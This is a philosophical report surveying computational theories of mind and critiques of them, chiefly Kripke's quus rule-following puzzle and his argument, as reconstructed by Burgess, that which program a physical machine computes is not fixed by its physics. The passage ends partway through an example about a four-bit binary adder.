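# Kripke, Popper and other critics of computational theories of mind, and the replies

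## What computational theories of mind claim

Computationalism is the view that mental states and processes are computations, whatever material carries them out. If it is right, a creature that reasons or remembers is going through steps that a suitably organised machine could also go through, and having a mind consists in running the right computations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out that computationalists think the mind literally is a computing system, not just that it resembles one, though they need not think that anyone could reprogram it like a laptop.

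Thomas Hobbes speculated in the seventeenth century that thinking breaks down into simple operations that a physical mechanism could perform. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing defined computation precisely using an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, which has a finite number of internal states and reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. A machine table lists, for every state and symbol, what the device does next and which state it enters. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that networks of neurons carry out computations in Turing's sense. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes the computational theory of mind as the main paradigm in cognitive science today, but also as a cluster of positions. Some computationalists think the mind works on sentence-like symbols according to rules. Others think it works like a neural network,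 such as ChatGPT, in which many simple units pass signals along weighted connections. On either version of the theory, being made of silicon would not by itself stop a machine from having a mind.

The best-known opponents of computational theories of mind include the American logician Saul Kripke, the philosopher of science Karl Popper and the philosopher of language John Searle. Their arguments make more sense once it is clear what computationalists believe and why.

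### Putnam's route from machines to minds

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, brought the theory into philosophy in the 1960s, when it competed with two other theories. Behaviourists took a mental state to be a disposition to behave in certain ways under given conditions. For them, being in pain meant being ready to wince and complain. Identity theorists took each type of mental state to be a type of brain state.

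Putnam began with an analogy in 1960. An engineer can describe a working Turing machine by its wiring, and a logician can describe the same machine by its machine table, which doesn't specify the wiring. Putnam suggested that a person might also have both a physical description and a more abstract one in terms of mental states. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, traced the idea through Putnam's papers and found that it was at first only an analogy. In 1960 Putnam still rejected the claim that machines think, and he doubted that human mental states form a causal system closed enough for anything like a machine table to describe.

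By 1967, when *The nature of mental states* first appeared, Putnam no longer had that doubt. The paper (Putnam, 1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Its case against the identity theorists rests on multiple realisability, the possibility that physically different systems run the same program or have the same mental state. Putnam assumed that octopuses feel pain. The identity theorist therefore has to find one physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs are all in when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in. Such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and are almost identical in structure, so perhaps evolution always produces the same physical basis for pain too. But the identity theorist needs every mental state to have a single physical basis. If hunger, say, has one physical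 basis in the octopus and another in the mammal, the theory fails, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists.

Putnam argued against the behaviourists by imagining two animals whose motor nerves have been cut. Both are paralysed, so they have the same dispositions to behave. If only one still has its sensory nerves, only that one will feel pain when injured. Pain must then depend partly on what happens between the stimulus and the behaviour.

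Putnam concluded that creatures in pain have a pattern of organisation in common. This view is called functionalism, and it holds that a mental state is the state it is because of its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Putnam's own variety, machine-state functionalism, identifies mental states with the states of an abstract computing machine called a probabilistic automaton. Unlike a Turing machine, it has sensory inputs and motor outputs in place of a tape, and its table gives only the probability of each next state.

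Putnam's octopus example supports the claim that organisation matters more than material, but it does not show that the organisation is computational. Piccinini found that none of Putnam's arguments against the two rival theories addressed this further claim. Putnam relied instead on a passing remark that "everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description". If that is true, we learn little about minds by calling them probabilistic automata.

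### A machine with two states

A very small machine shows what it means to identify a mental state with a machine state. The philosopher Ned Block gave the example of a drinks machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, set out its table like this:

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
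| Nickel | Give nothing; go to S2 | Give a Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Give a Coke; stay in S1 | Give a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine starts in S1. A customer puts in a nickel, nothing comes out, and the machine goes into S2. A second nickel brings a Coke, and the machine returns to S1. The two nickels have different effects because the machine is in a different state each time.

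So what is S2? It is tempting to call it "having five cents in credit", but the table contains nothing of the kind, and nothing about gears or circuits either. All it gives is how S1 and S2 relate to coins, to Cokes and to each other. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, showed how to turn such a table into a definition. Applied to the drinks machine, the method gives this: a machine is in S2 if it has some property Q, and there is another property P, such that

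- with P, a nickel produces nothing and leads to Q;
- with P, a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine with P;
- with Q, a nickel produces a Coke and leads to P;
- with Q, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel and leads to P.

S1 and S2 can be any pair of properties that fits the table, whether mechanical, electronic or, in principle, nonphysical. Block gives a crude picture of machine-state functionalism by treating S1 as wanting a dime and S2 as wanting a nickel, though no functionalist believes that a drinks machine wants anything. Functionalists claim that some far larger table describes a human being, and that pain or thirst is a state in that table just as S2 is a state in the drinks machine's. If so, one could define every mental state without using any mental words.

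The example also makes the argument from multiple realisability more precise. Being able to build the machine in wood or steel proves little, because wooden and steel objects can have the same temperature, which is a physical property. Block argued that it is very hard to think of a physical property shared by all the devices that satisfy this table and by nothing else.

### Lewis's causal roles and Fodor's inner sentences

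The American philosopher David Lewis arrived at functionalism without any machine. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, told a story about a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and goes on to say what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names before. All they know about X is the part X played. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who did those things, they have to conclude that X is Plum. Words like "pain", Lewis thought, work in the same way. The story is the stock of platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour cause one another, and "pain" names whatever plays the part that the platitudes give to pain. The argument then takes three lines:

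1. Pain is whatever occupies causal role R (from the meaning of the word).
2. Neural state N occupies causal role R (from physiology).
3. Therefore pain is neural state N.

Lewis's theory is an analysis of what the word "pain" means, whereas Putnam offered an empirical hypothesis about what pain turns out to be. Putnam also identified pain with the organisation itself, but for Lewis it is whatever fills the role, which is presumably a brain state in people and might be a state of the circuits in a robot. Block compared this with the phrase "the winning number", which picks out 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. Lewis's theory also doesn't require the causal relations to be computational.

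That last difference matters for machines, because computationalism implies that running the right program is enough for a mind, and functionalism alone does not. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes these positions and notes that a functionalist can agree with Searle that a simulated oven cooks no turkey. Such a functionalist may insist that a mind needs particular concrete inputs and outputs, such as real tissue damage and real screaming, and not just a running program.

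Jerry Fodor, who had been Putnam's student, kept the idea that the mind computes but changed what the computation works on. Fodor and Block had noticed in 1972 that a machine table has a fixed, finite number of states, while there seems to be no limit to the different thoughts a person could have. They also noticed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. If each thought is a separate state like S1 or S2, with no parts, it is unclear why. Fodor proposed a language of thought, a system of symbols in the brain that combine into inner sentences as words combine into spoken ones. On this view, to believe that John loves Mary is to stand in a certain relation to an inner sentence built from symbols for John, for loving and for Mary. The same symbols in another order give the thought that Mary loves John, and a finite vocabulary gives an unlimited number of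 sentences.

Fodor's theory covers less than Putnam's, since it deals with beliefs, desires and other states with content, but not with pains. It also leaves open what makes a belief the belief it is. A computationalist can hold that thinking is computation over inner sentences without holding that a belief's causal role determines its content, and so need not be a functionalist about beliefs.

### Programs, symbols and what they are about

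A machine table is an abstract object, like a recipe or a number. The drinks machine in a railway station is a physical object that implements the table if its physical states and the coins and cans passing through it correspond in the right way to the table's entries. Philosophers disagree about what counts as the right way. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) asked why people say that laptops compute but rarely say it of stomachs, hurricanes or rocks, and found the question notoriously difficult.

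Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what they mean. Take the rule "given a line with 'and' in the middle, copy whatever is to the left of it". A clerk who knows no English could apply it to "Snow is white and grass is green" and write down "Snow is white". The rule is syntactic because it mentions only shapes and positions, while the meaning and truth of "Snow is white" are matters of semantics. Yet when "and" joins two complete statements, the rule never leads from a true line to a false one. Logicians since Gottlob Frege have known how to write whole systems of such rules, and Fodor thought they explained how a physical thing can be rational. A mechanism that responds only to the form of its symbols can still go from truths to truths, provided that someone or something has chosen its rules well.

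Intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that Emmanuel Macron is French is about Macron, and it is true if he is French and false if he is not. A pebble is not about anything and cannot be true or false.

Some things have meaning only because someone uses or interprets them in a certain way. If a person ties a knot in a handkerchief as a reminder to call the dentist, the knot is about the dentist only because that person uses it that way. Philosophers call this derived meaning, and they call meaning that does not depend on anyone's use or interpretation original meaning. The usual example of original meaning is a thought, which can be about the dentist without anyone interpreting it. The drinks machine's S2 looks more like the knot. It means "five cents in credit" to the engineer and the customer, and it is hard to see to whom else it could mean anything. Much of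 the dispute over computationalism is about whether a more complicated computation could ever have original meaning.

### Three things called understanding

People who argue about whether a machine understands often mean different things by "understands". Sometimes they mean that the machine gives the right answers. In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of this kind, in which a judge converses with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a computer. Sometimes they mean that the machine knows what the words in its answers stand for. And sometimes they mean that it has conscious experience, so that there is something it is like to be the machine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) calls this phenomenal consciousness and distinguishes it from a system's having information available for reasoning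 and report.

Grasp of meaning is distinct from both correct performance and conscious experience. An actor who has learned a speech in Hungarian by ear may deliver it perfectly, while fully conscious, without knowing what a word of it means, so performance and experience together are not enough for grasp of meaning. Nor are they necessary at every moment, since a Hungarian in dreamless sleep still knows Hungarian. Computationalists can accept all this. For a functionalist, as Block explains, to understand the word "momentum" is to be in a functional state in which the word plays its proper part in thinking, planning and solving problems. This theory of grasp of meaning requires more than correct output, because it also concerns what happens inside.

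The arguments against computationalism from Popper to Kripke and Searle are mainly about grasp of meaning, and this report uses "understanding" in that sense unless it says otherwise. Performance is easier to test than grasp of meaning or experience. Experience is a separate problem with its own literature, which remains unsettled. In illustrative assessments of current language models by Chandaria and colleagues, the probability that the models are conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions.

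The critics ask five questions. Kripke, and after him the American philosopher James Ross, asked what determines which program a physical machine is running. Popper and Searle asked how physical causes or rules for handling shapes could by themselves determine what a word or symbol refers to. Popper also asked what makes an inference valid, as distinct from what causes it. Searle also asked whether computation is part of a system's physics or only of the descriptions people give of it, and Putnam, who had by then turned against the theory, raised a similar worry. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose asked whether human minds can do something that no algorithm can.

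## Kripke's puzzle about what "plus" means

If a mind's thinking is explained by the program it runs, there must be a fact about which program that is. Kripke used the example of a person doing simple arithmetic to raise doubts about this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about the later work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein had noticed that whatever someone does, some interpretation of a rule counts it as following that rule, so it is hard to see how the rule settles anything. Kripke turned this remark into a detailed argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that he presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of the wording.

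### 68 + 57

Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so for each person there is some number larger than any they have added. Suppose 57 is such a number for a woman called Jones. She is now asked "What is 68 plus 57?", works it out and answers 125. A sceptic tells her she should have answered 5.

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. The disagreement is about Jones's word. In the past, the sceptic suggests, she used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke called quus:

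- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 and 57 | 60 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Quus is a strange function, but it is defined as exactly as addition is. All the numbers Jones has added so far were below 57, so every answer she has given is right for both functions. If she meant quus, and wants to keep using "plus" as she did before, then the right answer is 5, not 125.

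Nobody believes that Jones meant quus, and Kripke called the suggestion wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the sceptic asks her what that fact is.

### A question about facts

The sceptic is asking whether any fact made it true that Jones meant addition, though this can sound like a question about whether she can prove it. Boghossian (1989) explained the difference in *The Rule-Following Considerations*. The sceptic lets Jones use every fact about her past behaviour, her body and what went through her mind, and assumes that her memory and arithmetic are perfect. If she still can't find anything that makes it true that she meant addition, ignorance can't be the reason, and the remaining explanation is that there was no such fact.

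The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If Jones meant addition by "plus", some fact about her made it so.
2. No fact about her fits addition without also fitting some function like quus.
3. Therefore Jones did not mean addition by "plus".

The same reasoning would show that Jones did not mean quus either, or anything else. The sceptic starts with what she meant in the past, because the two of them need words they both understand in order to talk. But his conclusion that there is no fact about what she meant also applies to what she means now.

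The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg has argued that Kripke's case depends on a step about whether Jones can justify her answer. *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* defends the usual reading, in which the case doesn't depend on questions of knowledge. Both sides agree that the conclusion is about what facts there are.

The puzzle also resembles the problem of induction, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect the future to be like the past. The sun has risen every morning so far, but that doesn't prove it will rise tomorrow. Still, there is a fact about whether it will rise, and anyone who waits until morning will find out. Waiting wouldn't settle what Jones meant, because even if she went on to answer a thousand questions about large numbers with the sum, those answers alone wouldn't rule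 out that she meant quus and got all thousand wrong.

Kripke compared Wittgenstein's problem with Hume's but also called it the most radical and original sceptical problem yet. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* describes this combination as strange. The two problems are alike in that both start from a finite record and concern cases beyond it, but they raise different questions about those cases. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) also distinguish them in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, when they apply Kripke's puzzle to testing language models.

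### Rules, images and simplicity

Kripke defended the second premise by ruling out candidates one by one, so the strength of his defense depends on how complete his list is. Jones's past answers are already ruled out because they fit both functions.

Jones may protest that she learned addition as a rule, not as a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles into one heap and y into another, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless it was made by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Everything Jones has ever counted fits that meaning too.

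Jones could appeal instead to a law of arithmetic. When one of two numbers goes up by one, so does their sum. For example, 3 + 56 is 59, so 3 + 57 is 60. Quus breaks this law, since 3 quus 57 is 5. But the law rules out quus only if Jones meant it to hold for every number, and the sceptic can ask whether by "every number" she meant only those below 57. If she offers another rule to explain what she meant, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too. If she insists that one of these rules allows only one interpretation, she has to explain what makes that rule different, which is what the sceptic asked for in the first place.

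Nor can the fact be something in Jones's experience, such as a mental image or a special feeling that comes only with meaning addition. Even if she feels a particular tingle whenever she uses "plus", the tingle doesn't make 125 the right answer to 68 + 57. An image helps a little more, but it needs interpreting too. Suppose she explains "green" by a mental picture of a green patch. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Before that date, a picture of a green patch is just as good a picture of grue, so it doesn't settle which of the two she means.

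Another objection is that addition is simpler than quus, so we should assume Jones means addition, just as scientists choose the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data. Kripke replied that simplicity can help someone choose between two accounts of a fact, but it can't supply the fact. Besides, Jones doesn't work out what she means by looking for the simplest theory of her past answers. She just knows, or seems to. David Lewis tried to defend the idea by arguing that addition is objectively the more natural of the two things to mean, which would at least make the difference part of the world and not only of people's theories.

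### What Jones would have said

The most promising candidate is a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, nobody asked Jones last year for the sum of 68 and 57, but if somebody had, she would have answered 125. That is a fact about Jones last year, and it excludes quus. So perhaps meaning addition by "plus" is being disposed to give the sum of x and y when asked for x plus y.

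Much of the case for computationalism depends on whether this appeal to dispositions works, because a functional state is also partly a matter of what the creature in it would do under various conditions. If dispositions can't settle what Jones means by "plus", it is hard to see how a functional state could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that Kripke's attack applies to two of the most popular kinds of theory of content. One identifies a word's meaning with its role in a person's thinking, and the other with whatever in the world is suitably connected with the person's use of the word.

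Kripke made three objections.

#### There are too few of them

Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic therefore redefines quus to agree with addition for every pair of numbers that Jones is disposed to add, and to give 5 for every other pair. Everything Jones would ever say fits this function as well as it fits addition.

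The usual reply is that people ascribe dispositions on the basis of what happens in suitable conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, although it won't dissolve in water already saturated with salt. Jones is likewise disposed to give the sum, although her short life and small brain prevent her from adding enormous numbers. Kripke had foreseen this reply. Nobody knows what Jones would answer if someone stuffed her head with enough extra brain to take in those numbers. She might go mad, or start answering by some rule like quus. If the dispositionalist specifies that she would still be carrying out her intention to add, the account assumes what it was supposed to explain.

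Jerry Fodor thought Kripke was asking too much. Physicists rely on the ideal gas laws without knowing what would happen if there were perfectly elastic molecules. A generalisation about ideal conditions can be legitimate even when nobody can describe those conditions in detail. Boghossian took a similar view in 1989 and thought it was up to Kripke to show that this particular idealisation was illegitimate.

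The British philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that a finite thing can have infinitely many dispositions. A glass is disposed to break if struck here, or there, or on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before reaching Alpha Centauri. For Jones, the right answer to a sum with a huge number is the one she would reach by repeating procedures she is already disposed to use. This seems the best form of the reply, because it doesn't depend on guesses about giant brains. To add 68 and 57 by columns, Jones adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. Knowing how to add the hundred possible pairs of digits and how to carry is enough to add numbers of any length.

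But her dispositions fit more than one procedure. She could be repeating "go on until the digits run out" or "go on for a trillion columns and then write 5", since at one column a second a trillion columns would take more than thirty thousand years. Saying that she is using the first procedure assumes that she is following one rule and not another, which was the point at issue.

By 2015 Boghossian had come to think that the objection succeeds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his reason. A glass on Alpha Centauri would still be the same glass, but Jones would need, say, a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous numbers, and what such a being would do reveals little about Jones. With a brain that size she would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and nobody takes that as a sign that she has the potential to be a world champion.

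Blackburn and Fodor show that finiteness isn't a problem for dispositions in general, but they don't explain how Jones's dispositions favour addition over a function that differs from it only on sums she can't compute.

#### Some of them are dispositions to err

Some people regularly make the same mistake in arithmetic. Smith, for example, always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 plus 19. We would ordinarily say that Smith means addition by "plus" but makes mistakes. A dispositionalist who infers what Smith means from the answers Smith is disposed to give has to say that Smith means some other function and computes it correctly.

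Boghossian considered the problem of mistakes more serious than finitude, and it isn't specific to numbers. On a dark enough night, most people would call a horsey-looking cow a horse. If "horse" means whatever they are disposed to apply it to, then it means "horse or cow", and they were right to call the cow a horse. Boghossian noticed that Ned Block, in a survey of theories that identify a word's meaning with its role in thinking, had asked whether that role should be the one the word ideally has or the one it actually has for people, and had preferred not to answer. Boghossian thought a theorist must answer, because a theory based on what people actually do can't account for mistakes.

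The obvious repair is to count only some dispositions, such as those a person has in good conditions. The theorist must then say which conditions are good without mentioning meaning, truth or correctness. Some have suggested the conditions in which the person learned the word, or those in which the mind works as evolution shaped it to. In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren proposed that Jones means addition if she reliably gives the sum in normal situations, meaning those in which nothing such as drink, exhaustion or drugs in the air interferes with her thinking.

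The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed Jones who gives the sum might still mean something like quus and be getting it wrong, and that Warren can exclude this only by adding that she means addition. This seems unfair to Warren, who proposes that meaning addition consists in having that disposition. Someone who accepts the proposal will deny that the case is possible. A better test is whether the proposal gives the right verdict on ordinary mistakes. It does for mistakes people make when drunk, but Smith can forget to carry while sober, and a cow in the dark can fool people who are wide awake. Unless "normal" conditions come to mean those in which the person gets it right, the proposal will count some of these mistakes as correct. The reply therefore works for many errors but fails for those that persist in good conditions, and nobody has yet produced a list of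 such conditions that most philosophers accept.

#### They are about what Jones will do

Kripke thought that if Jones meant addition, she should answer 125 if she wants to keep to what she meant. He objected that the dispositionalist concludes instead that she will answer 125. She may be tired and answer 115, and then she has failed to do as she intended. Kripke held that almost all the objections to dispositionalism come down to this objection.

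Appealing to ideal conditions doesn't obviously help here. Ginsborg (2011) returns to the example of salt in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*. Salt that doesn't dissolve fails to show its disposition, but it hasn't done anything wrong. So even if Jones would answer 125 in ideal conditions, it is unclear why answering 115 should be a mistake.

Ginsborg's own solution was to add to the disposition a sense that one's response is appropriate. She imagined a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people but doesn't yet know what adding two is. After 40, the child says 42, and she is surprised if anyone suggests 43. She can't cite a rule, but she thinks 42 belongs there. A parrot can learn to say "green" when it sees green things, and may do so as reliably as a child, but Ginsborg supposed that it has no sense of its response as fitting. On Ginsborg's account,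 Jones means addition if she is disposed to give the sum and, each time, to regard her answer as appropriate given how she has used "plus" before. If she forgets to carry and answers 115, she has failed to give the answer she was disposed to regard as appropriate, so in a sense she has made a mistake.

This explains how a disposition could leave room for an "ought", but Ginsborg assumed in that paper that other replies had already dealt with finitude and error. If they haven't, both problems return. Jones can take only so many answers as appropriate before she dies, and a child who confidently continues with 43 feels just as sure that it belongs. Ginsborg answered that 42 is appropriate after 40 and 43 isn't, and that people's intuition about this needs no further support, but the sceptic will want to know what makes 42 appropriate.

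### Is meaning normative at all?

Kripke's third objection assumes the normativity of meaning, the claim that what someone means by a word fixes how they ought to use it, not only how they will use it. Philosophers have debated this claim in its own right since 1982, and much of the debate is about how strong the "ought" is.

On the weakest reading, to claim that meaning is normative is only to claim that words have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to grass and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. Hardly anyone denies this familiar fact, and in 1989 Boghossian regarded normativity as a new name for it. On a stronger reading, a speaker who means green by "green" has an obligation, or at least some reason, to use the word one way and not another. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, describes people who follow a rule as seeming to be both guided and constrained by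 something general, and many readers of Kripke have wanted meaning to guide speakers in this way.

Opponents of the stronger reading include Fodor, Anandi Hattiangadi, Åsa Wikforss and, in his later work, Boghossian. They point to cases like lying. Someone who is hiding a friend from an attacker and tells the attacker that the house is empty has said something false, but she may have done exactly what she ought to have done. If liars usually do wrong, that is because of a moral rule about honesty, and the meaning of "empty" explains only why the sentence is false. Daniel Whiting, who defends normativity, holds that there is a real obligation not to apply words incorrectly, but that other considerations can outweigh it. His position is consistent, but examples alone can't establish it, since both sides can describe the lie in their own terms.

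The opponents seem to be right, since a false statement is incorrect whether or not anybody has a reason to avoid making it. But this helps dispositionalists less than they might hope, because even the weakest reading requires a difference between using a word correctly and using it incorrectly. Smith's missing carries and the cow in the dark show how hard it is to get that difference out of dispositions. The third objection depends on the second in the sense that, if someone did find a way to select only the dispositions to use words correctly, without mentioning meaning, it is not clear what would be left of the third. Boghossian put this question to Kripke's supporters, and thought the answer would depend on the details of the theory.

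### A state of its own kind

The last candidate is that meaning addition is a state of its own kind, not made up of anything else. Kripke admitted that this proposal might be irrefutable, but he called it desperate. Jones's mind is finite, yet the state would somehow have to contain the right answers to infinitely many questions she has never thought about, and she would have to know about the state without inferring it from anything. Several philosophers, among them Boghossian and Colin McGinn, have replied that Kripke never showed what is wrong with this proposal. They say he assumed, without argument, that facts about meaning must consist in facts of some other sort.

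They are right that calling a state mysterious doesn't show that it doesn't exist. But a computationalist who hopes to explain meaning by computation can't accept this proposal, because on this view nothing explains meaning. The proposal also gives no account of what makes Jones's state one of meaning addition, beyond the assertion that it is one.

Kripke thought that nobody could accept the sceptic's conclusion. None of the candidate facts he considered picks out addition, and he did not claim to have found one that does. He tried instead to do without such a fact by appealing to the community of speakers around Jones.

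## Kripke's argument that malfunction is not a physical fact

A pocket calculator gives 125 for 68 + 57, just as Jones does. Jones can at least say that she means addition and not quus, even if that doesn't satisfy the sceptic, whereas the calculator can't be asked. Its makers can say what they built it to do, but Kripke asked whether anything about the calculator itself makes it a machine for addition rather than for some function like quus. He concluded that nothing does, and that the same is true of the brain if the brain is a computer. Computationalists would then be explaining thought by the program the brain is running, when there is no fact about which program that is.

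### An unpublished lecture

Kripke hinted at the argument in a long footnote on pages 35 to 37 of his 1982 book. The philosopher John Burgess tells its history in *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016). The footnote begins with remarks by Wittgenstein about ideal and real machines. Kripke mentions functionalism only halfway through, saying that he won't discuss it but that his points about machines should apply to it too. He hoped to say more elsewhere, and did so in 1984 in lectures at Duke University and at a Wittgenstein conference in Kirchberg am Wechsel, Austria.

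In 2016 the Saul Kripke Center in New York was editing a transcript of the Austrian lecture for publication, but the transcript still hasn't appeared. The Center's *Archive* page lists the lecture as "Lessons on Functionalism and Automata", an address given on 23 August 1984. The Center's *Published Articles*, a list that runs to 2024, two years after Kripke's death, doesn't include the lecture. *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (Ramos-Díaz 2026) describes Kripke's talks on the subject as still unpublished.

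Most readers therefore depend on two accounts, Burgess's and an earlier one by the philosopher Jeff Buechner, *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011). Burgess worked mainly from the transcript of the Austrian lecture, in which Kripke emphasised that he was speaking for himself and not for Wittgenstein. Buechner used a 1984 transcript and tapes of other versions. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Buechner acknowledged that the 2011 account separates Kripke's claims from Buechner's own only in direct quotations, so Burgess is the safer source for what Kripke said.

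### What a thing does and what it is for

Burgess begins with the word "function". The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines it as an activity or purpose, and these can come apart. An artificial heart pumps blood, and its designer built it to pump blood, so pumping is both its activity and its purpose. A natural heart pumps blood too. But if it is a product of natural selection, no designer meant it to do anything. Animals with an efficient way of moving fluids around their bodies simply survived and reproduced better than animals without one. Burgess concludes that a Darwinian can say that pumping blood is what the heart does, but not that it is what the heart is for. (In mathematics a function is something else again, a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition and quus are functions in that sense.)

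Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, so their theory should need only the idea of activity, not purpose. But they usually explain it by comparing the mind with things that people designed for a purpose, such as computers, pumps and, in one introduction, mousetraps. A mousetrap that stays open when a mouse takes the cheese has failed only because somebody made it to catch mice. Burgess reads Kripke's remarks on functionalism as one long warning against sliding from activity to purpose.

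### Why a finite machine can't multiply

Suppose someone is asked "What is thirteen times fourteen?" and, after a moment's thought, says "One hundred eighty-two". According to machine-state functionalism, the person's brain ran part of a program in that moment. The obvious account of what makes it a program for multiplying is that it gives the product of any two numbers.

Kripke objected that the brain has limited storage, so the realistic comparison is with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no endless tape. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length, but it can't multiply them.

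It adds column by column from the right, as Jones does, reading one pair of digits and writing one digit of the answer at each step. It needs only two states, "nothing to carry" and "one to carry", even for numbers with a million digits, because it only has to store the carry.

Multiplying longer numbers takes more memory. Imagine an automaton that reads and writes in the same way, has 100 states, and must multiply 1 followed by 200 zeros by itself. The answer is 1 followed by 400 zeros. By the time the automaton has read all 201 digits of both numbers, it has written 201 zeros and still has to write 199 more and then a 1. With no more input, each step depends only on its current state. Within 100 steps it must return to a state it has already been in since the input ended, and after that it can only repeat itself. It has written only zeros so far, so it will write zeros forever and never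 reach the 1. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer numbers.

This is a mathematical result, and functionalists don't have to dispute it. It rules out only the requirement that a brain running a multiplication program give the right product in every case. A functionalist can say that the brain runs the program as far as its memory allows.

### Nultiplication

A Turing machine's tape has no end, so there are machine tables for multiplying numbers of any length. Kripke thought "Turing program" would be a better name than "Turing machine", because a Turing machine isn't a piece of hardware. Any hardware that implements one does so imperfectly. Gears stick, components melt and storage runs out. Every physical machine occasionally gives a wrong answer and eventually breaks down. So no physical machine gives the product of every pair of numbers, even if its program specifies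 how to calculate it.

Burgess then invents a function he calls nultiplication. It gives the product of two numbers if both are smaller than some enormous number N, and 0 otherwise. Burgess takes N to be a power of ten safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. A number with a hundred or so digits would already exceed that, but computers multiply numbers with over six hundred digits when they encrypt messages, so N must be much larger. If we choose an N with more digits than there are particles, nobody could ever write it out in full, and every correct product that anyone has ever written out is also a correct nultiplication.

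There are programs for nultiplication as well as for multiplication, and a machine that multiplies imperfectly also nultiplies imperfectly. What makes the machine an implementation of one program and not the other?

Opening a machine may not settle which function it computes. A program for nultiplication would have to check whether the numbers were smaller than N, so we could look for the part that does the checking. But Ramos-Díaz discusses a much simpler device, a conductor that takes in electrical pulses at one end and sends them out at the other. If three go in, three come out, so it seems to compute the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. However, its construction limits it to ten pulses, and if more go in, nothing comes out. Ramos-Díaz defines another function, "quidentity", which returns numbers up to the limit unchanged and returns 0 for larger ones. We can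 describe the device as a very limited machine for identity or as an excellent machine for quidentity. It needs no extra part to detect large numbers, because its physical limit already stops them from getting through.

### Malfunctioning as what?

The functionalist will probably reply that the machine would give the product if it didn't malfunction. Burgess considers Kripke's response the most important point in the discussion.

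An object malfunctions if it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and physics has not dealt with what objects are supposed to do since the seventeenth century, when people stopped explaining the fall of heavy bodies by saying that they were trying to get to their proper place. Burgess therefore treats malfunctioning as a relation between an object and a program, even though "is malfunctioning" looks like "is hot" or "is cracked", which describe an object without mentioning anything else. A machine that gives 0 for a pair of numbers greater than N is malfunctioning if we consider it an implementation of a program for multiplication, but working correctly if we consider it an implementation of a program for nultiplication. Burgess allows that once we have specified the program, whether the object is malfunctioning may well be a physical matter, but we can't use that fact to find out which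 program to specify.

For example, an electronic adder might add two numbers from 0 to 15, each consisting of four binary digits, or bits. The result also has four bits, so it can't be above 15. Many adders have an extra output for the fifth bit, the carry, but this one doesn't. The sum of 9 and 8 is 17, which is 10001 in binary. The adder loses the 1 on the left and gives 0001, which is 1.

Whether the adder's answer of 1 is wrong depends on what the adder is supposed to compute. If it is supposed to do ordinary addition, the answer is wrong because the sum was too large for the adder, which is called overflow. If it is supposed to do addition modulo 16, where counting starts again from 0 after 15, then 1 is correct. The voltages in the circuit are the same in both cases.

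Now suppose a short circuit makes the leftmost bit of the output stick at 0. For 5 + 4, the adder gives 0001, or 1, instead of 1001, or 9. This is wrong for ordinary addition and for addition modulo 16, but it is correct for addition modulo 8, so whether the output is an error still depends on how we describe the adder.

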